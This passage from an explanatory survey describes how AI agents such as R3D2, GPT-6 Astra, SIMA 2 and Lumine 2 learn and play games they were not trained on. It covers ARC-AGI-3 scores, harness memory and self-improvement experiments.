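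R3D2 learns through self-play. One version trained with a fixed number of players. Another trained on games with two to five players, within the same total training budget, and was competitive at every number of players.

To test transfer, the researchers replaced some players in each team with agents trained with a different number of players. These mixed teams still played well without further training. A comparison agent that read the same text but had a fixed list of outputs did worse, particularly when it moved to a game with fewer possible actions. Text input alone therefore does not explain R3D2's success.

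In two-player games, R3D2 scored about as well with partners from separate training runs as with copies of itself. An ordinary self-play agent scored much lower with such partners. R3D2 also worked well with agents trained by off-belief learning, a method designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. The version trained on games with various numbers of players seemed to cooperate better with other kinds of agent than the one trained only on two-player games, perhaps because it had encountered more varied strategies.

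Sudhakar and colleagues used only three training runs per method, and all the partners were programs. The tests measured how well R3D2 played with each partner from the start. They show that its conventions are compatible with those of other agents, but they don't measure whether it learns a partner's conventions during play. Sudhakar and colleagues propose testing this next by giving new partners a few games to adjust to each other.

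## General-purpose models in games they have not seen

R3D2 uses language models only to turn text into embeddings, and it still had to learn Hanabi through self-play. A large general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, can instead choose actions in a game that nobody trained it to play. Its training data includes an enormous amount of text and usually images, so it starts with useful knowledge, for example that keys open doors and that a shrinking bar may be a timer.

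The model plays through a harness, a program that connects it to the game. The harness sends the model the current screen or a description of it, passes the model's reply to the game as an action, and then sends the model the result. The model's weights stay fixed, so anything it finds out has to be kept outside them to carry over from one request to the next. The model can write notes for itself or a program that simulates the game, or the harness can keep the model's earlier reasoning.

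### ARC-AGI-3 and its first scores

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well a player copes with an unfamiliar game. Onoda and colleagues used its puzzle games to test world models. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each with at least six levels, the first of which is an easy introduction. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and may be able to click on a square. Nothing moves between the player's actions. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

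*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games designed to keep earlier knowledge from helping. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers avoided similarities with existing games. To check that two games differed enough, they tested whether a single program at most half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. They also ran random players for a million steps to make sure nobody could pass the introductory level by luck.

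A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For this comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one without lowering its score.

At least two people without special training solved every game. In March 2026, the leading AI models all scored below 1%.

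### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 misunderstood the games

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games for reasons why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. The solution was to rotate the container to the right position and then dip it to reproduce a target pattern, but Opus never combined the two.

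The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, although it worked quite differently. In other cases, the models mistook the game for Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted actions testing the rules of those games.

In a third kind of failure, a model solved a level without learning the game. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character, which was wrong but happened to work. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus tried to fill each target by clicking on it. It never recovered and scored 2.04% on the whole game.

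Bayes' rule shows why the win should not have made Opus more confident. Suppose a wrong theory and the correct one are equally likely, and each gives the same clicks a 90% chance of completing the level. After the win, both are still equally likely. To tell them apart, the player needs to try an action that would have different results under the two theories, and an easy first level may not require one.

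Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but often failed to turn the right one into a plan. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went back to comparing the game with Tetris and Pong. The evidence about GPT-5.5's reasoning is less direct, because it comes from separate runs in which the model was encouraged to explain itself, not from the runs that produced its score.

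### What small models did with notes and code

Developers can also improve the harness. A contest for open-source entries, whose first stage ended on June 30, 2026, required much smaller models. The three winners used models with 27 to 31 billion weights (ARC Prize, 2026).

The first-place entry, The Duck, by Tufa Labs, treats each game as a programming problem. The harness stores the game state in Python variables, and the model writes and runs short programs to examine the state and choose actions. The model can view the board as an image or a grid of characters, and zoom in on parts of it. When the conversation gets too long, the harness drops the oldest messages.

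The second-place entry, Reki, works from images of recent screens and writes no code. Its model describes what changed and plans the next one to four actions. About every ten steps, it updates its notes on what it has learned. A few hand-written rules help it explore. For example, if clicking on one type of object never changes anything, the program stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level.

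Adding tools and components did not necessarily help. Tufa Labs found that its model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. The third-place entry, forge, could generate several possible actions and choose among them, but its best run had all the components for this switched off. Tools that work on the public games may rely on features that the hidden games lack. Results on the public games also predicted the official ranking poorly, according to forge's developer.

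### GPT-6 Astra and the value of memory

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores with two harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings. With the Standard harness, Astra has to decide what to write in its notes for later requests. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit its context window.

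| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model, Astra, played with both harnesses, so it could work out the rules of nearly all these games. With the Standard harness, it often failed to retain that understanding. More reasoning helped a lot there, perhaps because Astra wrote better notes or could reconstruct what the notes left out. With the Provider Adapter, even the lowest reasoning setting scored 34 points more than the best Standard result.

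Small losses of information can add up over a long game. Suppose a game takes 50 requests, and at each one the notes have a 99% chance of keeping everything important. The chance that they keep everything important for the whole game is then 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the chance at each request is 99.9%, the chance for the whole game rises to about 95%. A player can rediscover a lost rule, but this takes extra actions, which lower the score.

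The tests also cost less with the Provider Adapter, about $17,000 to $23,000 depending on the reasoning effort, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter. But ARC Prize both kept the hidden reasoning and compressed the conversation, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

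With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes people who did not complete the level, so it probably overstates human efficiency. Once a model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it learned to solve the games.

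Astra wrote unusually compact notes in a shorthand it invented to record where objects were, which control changed which part of the board, and the order of actions. One plan was to lengthen one coloured mechanism, shorten another and then shorten the first again.

With a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program that found paths, then one that included the rules of combat, one that predicted the patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. These programs are code world models, but Astra worked out the rules from its own play, whereas Gemini received them in writing in Lehrach and colleagues' experiments. People in the ARC-AGI-3 tests had no such tools, so the comparison with the human baseline does not apply to these runs.

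ARC Prize stresses that the benchmark has a narrow format, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, and does not represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so a model can settle a question with a single observation. The games also do not advance while the model is choosing an action.

### Acting in real time

Most video games keep running while a model decides what to do, so a model that controls a character has to recognise what is on the screen and press the right keys within a fraction of a second. This limits how large the model can be and how long it can reason.

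In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team first tested whether ordinary Gemini models could follow short instructions, such as gathering wood, in three research environments and seven commercial games. The small, fast Flash-Lite model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Pro model 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. A model that knows a lot about games can therefore still fail at most tasks when it has to control one.

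SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite trained to play games. It sees the screen and outputs key presses and mouse movements, along with written reasoning and replies to the user. Most of its gameplay data came from recordings of people, with a written instruction for each stretch of play. Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of examples. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA agent, which had no Gemini model, and came close to experienced human players, though it was still weak at combat.

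After this training, the model scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a programming test. The researchers had mixed Gemini's earlier training data with the gameplay data to limit such losses.

SIMA 2 was tested on two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. In each, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of the 50 task categories, compared with two for the first SIMA.

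People who had played other video games, but not ASKA or Minecraft, completed 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks on their first attempts. The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching this level but cautions against reading too much into the comparison. People's failures more often came from running out of time, and the agent's from poor exploration. People also learned so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks, so the comparison does not show who adapts faster.

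SIMA 2 also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game it was not trained on, while a person gave it instructions. This shows that its control skills carry over to a new game, but the person did much of the planning.

### Lumine 2 and long story games

Lumine 2, released in December 2026, can play for many hours without such instructions. Its predecessor, described in *Lumine* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), learned from 2,400 hours of recorded play and could already complete missions in unfamiliar games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports training the new agent on more than 10,000 hours from 134 games. It took the agent 23.7 hours to finish the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 and about 23 to finish that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2.

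It also finished the story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that it can handle new missions, but the expansion shares its controls, menus and combat with the base game, so it counts as new content rather than a new game among the changes described in the first section.

Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero are better tests of transfer, since Lumine 2 had not trained on either title. Zou reports that the agent made hours of meaningful progress in those games, which is a weaker result than finishing the story. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that 14 of the 35 games in the evaluation were new to the agent. The published material gives no success rates or retry counts for individual games, so readers can't calculate how much worse the agent does in an unfamiliar game.

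Lumine 2 has one memory that holds the last 24 seconds of play and another that holds selected information from several minutes. The Cyberpunk run took more than 400,000 actions at five per second, so nearly all of its history was outside both memories at any moment. This is easier to handle in story games because they usually display the current objective and save the player's progress. An agent gets less help in a game whose rules it has to discover.

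Zou finds that the recurring failures involve memory and in-context learning, and that basic control is no longer the main obstacle. The memory failures are consistent with the large effect of memory on Astra's scores.

Training on many games can also provide a good starting point for fine-tuning. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate human play in many games, then fine-tuned it on new ones. Its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch. A rise from 25% to 38% would be a gain of that size.

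### Learning without a teacher

A model that plays a new game poorly might improve by practising alone, but this is hard because nobody tells it what to practise or whether it succeeded.

The SIMA Team had SIMA 2 train on its own scored attempts at tasks in ASKA. One Gemini model can suggest the tasks, and another scores video of each attempt from 0 to 100. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent's scores rose over several rounds until all of them passed 50, the success threshold, and some exceeded those of human players. Because this is fine-tuning, the improvement lasts. However, Gemini's ratings both guided the training and measured the result, so part of the rise could come from behaviour that Gemini overrates. The researchers had reduced this risk by adjusting the scoring instructions to agree with human judgements.

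*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests self-improvement more broadly, using ten Game Boy games from five series. Agents can practise freely in the first game of each series, but they get no demonstrations, instructions or rewards from the game. They are then tested on 50 short tasks in each game, including the second game of each series, which they have never played. In a Bomberman game, for example, one task is to activate a switch with a bomb, so the agent has to place the bomb correctly and get out of the way.

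Without any practice, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. The models often misjudged where things were on the screen and were better at using menus than at walking up to a character and starting a conversation. No model completed more than 22% of the tasks in the hardest game, from the point-and-click series Deja Vu.

The researchers then tried three ways for another model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, to improve on its starting average of 40.7%.

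The first attempt used a world model trained for each game to predict the next screen after every possible button press. The agent chose the button whose predicted screen looked most promising. The predictions were too inaccurate to be useful, and average task completion fell by 3.4%.

A method similar to SIMA 2's did much worse. The model proposed its own tasks, attempted them and learned to imitate the attempts it judged successful. Average task completion fell to 22.6%. In Pokémon Red, where the model had practised, it fell from 38.8% to 8.2%, so poor transfer to new games cannot be the only cause. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model often misjudged its attempts, which would have led it to imitate failures. SIMA 2 had the advantages of a judge adjusted to human ratings and of extensive earlier training in controlling games.

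The third method, which the researchers devised themselves, rewards a separate agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. A random projection compresses each screen into a list of numbers z, and the reward is

r = 1 − maxᵢ cos(z, zᵢ),

where the zᵢ are the screens it has already seen and cos measures how similar two of them are. If the most similar earlier screen has a similarity of 0.95, the reward is only 0.05. If the agent enters a new area and the highest similarity is 0.4, the reward is 0.6. Later rounds of exploration start with all screens from earlier rounds on the list, so the agent has to find something else.

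The language model then studies the sequences that led to unusual screens and writes a guide. In Deja Vu, for example, it learned that a player has to select the eye symbol before clicking on an object to inspect it. The guide raised task completion in Bomberman Pocket from 72% to 88%, although no one had practised in that game. But it lowered results in both Deja Vu games and in Pokémon Crystal by 17% to 29% in relative terms, and the overall average rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. A written guide can also mislead a model, as a wrong theory did in ARC-AGI-3.

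Ashok and colleagues tested smaller and cheaper models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, so the contrast with Astra's 99.9% does not mean that the best models cannot play Game Boy games. The games also require accurate perception and timing, which ARC-AGI-3 was designed not to test.

### What counts as an unseen game

A general-purpose model may have read guides to a game or seen images of it without ever playing it. "Unseen" can therefore mean several things:

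| Earlier exposure | Example |
|---|---|
| Recordings of the game itself | Lumine 2 in Cyberpunk 2077 |
| Recordings of the base game, but not the new content | Lumine 2 in Phantom Liberty |
| No gameplay training, but a lot of text and images | SIMA 2 in Minecraft |
| Very little information about the game | Language models in Pokémon Brown |
| Hidden games designed to differ from known ones | GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 |

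The SIMA Team chose its two held-out games with Gemini's prior knowledge in mind. Minecraft tests whether the agent can apply what Gemini already knows about a famous game. ASKA only became available in June 2024, so Gemini had probably learned much less about it.

Ashok and colleagues measured the effect of such knowledge with four Pokémon games. The leading models could answer nearly every question about how to progress through the official games Red and Crystal, but got less than 30% of such questions right for the fan-made games Brown and Prism. Among the things GPT-5 knew about the official games was that the player can enter one city by buying a drink from a vending machine on a department store's roof and giving it to the thirsty guards. A human player would have to discover this.

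The researchers then had one agent, based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, play these games from the start. On the first frame of Pokémon Red, it planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by walking out of town. Within 100 rounds it had its first Pokémon, won a battle and reached the next city. It later got stuck because it forgot it already had a Pokémon and kept trying to choose another. In Pokémon Brown, the player has to walk south to the neighbouring town to get a first Pokémon, but the agent talked to people in the houses of the starting town and never left.

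Brown's opening may be harder, since walking out of town in Red immediately triggers the next event. But the agent's first plan in Red relied on information the screen did not show, and the researchers saw the same pattern in Crystal and Prism. Completing Pokémon Red is therefore weak evidence that a model can find its way through an unfamiliar game. Earlier systems that finished official Pokémon games also had help from harnesses that read information such as walkable squares directly from the game's memory.

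Hiding the test games prevents a model from memorising them, but the model may still have trained on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes signs of this for the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours as those benchmarks do, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions.

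Developers could do the same with games in ARC-AGI-3's format. Astra's scores do not show how much of the rise from below 1% came from such practice rather than from better general reasoning. In either case, Astra had to discover the rules of each hidden game while playing it. AdA also trained on an enormous number of tasks before it adapted to new ones. But if practice with the format was important, the score is a less reliable guide to how well Astra would play games in other formats.

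Earlier knowledge can also be out of date. After a patch, a model trained on guides to the old version might overvalue a weakened card, as SpireZero did. Unlike SpireZero, the model can read the patch notes, but it would have to follow them rather than the much larger amount of old advice in its training data.

### Strategy, chance and opponents

Playing a strategic game well takes more than discovering its rules. The best language model won 35% of its games in Slay the Spire 2, which is good for a player without billions of practice decisions, but SpireZero won 60% on the same version.

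A patch could temporarily put the language model ahead of the specialist. A loss as large as the Fool's 34 percentage points after version 0.114 would take the specialist from 60% to 26%. If the language model kept its 35% by reading the new card texts, it would be the better player until the specialist had retrained. This calculation is hypothetical because the 34-point loss concerned one character and the language model might also get worse.

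Chance makes strategic lessons much harder to learn during play. In ARC-AGI-3, pressing a button once can show what it does. Suppose instead that a player wants to know whether a new card raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The standard error of the difference between two win rates, with n games each, is about

√(0.5 / n).

The player needs about 800 games with the card and 800 without it for the 5-point difference to be two standard errors. Careful note-taking doesn't reduce that number if the only evidence is who won. A player can learn faster by working out the card's effects, and general knowledge or a simulator helps with that.

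Knowing the rules does not guarantee good moves. In Lehrach and colleagues' experiments, Gemini chose Connect Four moves far less well than a search that used a simulator Gemini had written. In games with a manageable number of moves, a language model may therefore be more useful for writing and updating the simulator than for playing. Astra combines the two roles by writing its own solvers, but the published examples are puzzles in which the other characters follow fixed rules.

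Adaptive opponents create a further problem because, unlike a theory about a puzzle, a correct theory about an opponent may stop being true once the player starts to use it. ARC-AGI-3 and GameBoyWorlds contain no opponents of this kind. The language models that struggled at hide-and-seek against an adaptive program were older, so their results are a poor guide to how Astra would do against one. A high score on puzzles does not show this either.

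If a harness clears the model's notes after every match, an opponent who finds a trick can repeat it, as the Go adversaries did against a frozen KataGo. If the harness keeps the notes, the model can learn from its losses, but an opponent can also mislead the model by deliberately playing badly early in a series.

Fast competitive games also limit how long an agent can take to choose each action. Lumine 2 chooses one every 200 milliseconds, and Faisal reports that it is based on a model with only 9 billion weights. Astra's strength depends on reasoning that would take far too long to fit between two such actions. *SIMA 2* describes one way to combine a fast model with a slower one. A larger Gemini Pro model looks at recent play every few steps, gives SIMA 2 its next instruction and writes a summary for itself to use later. Together, they followed a diagram to gather materials and build a campfire.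 In a competitive match, the slower model could plan while the faster one fights, but its instructions would have to arrive before the opponent's actions made them obsolete.
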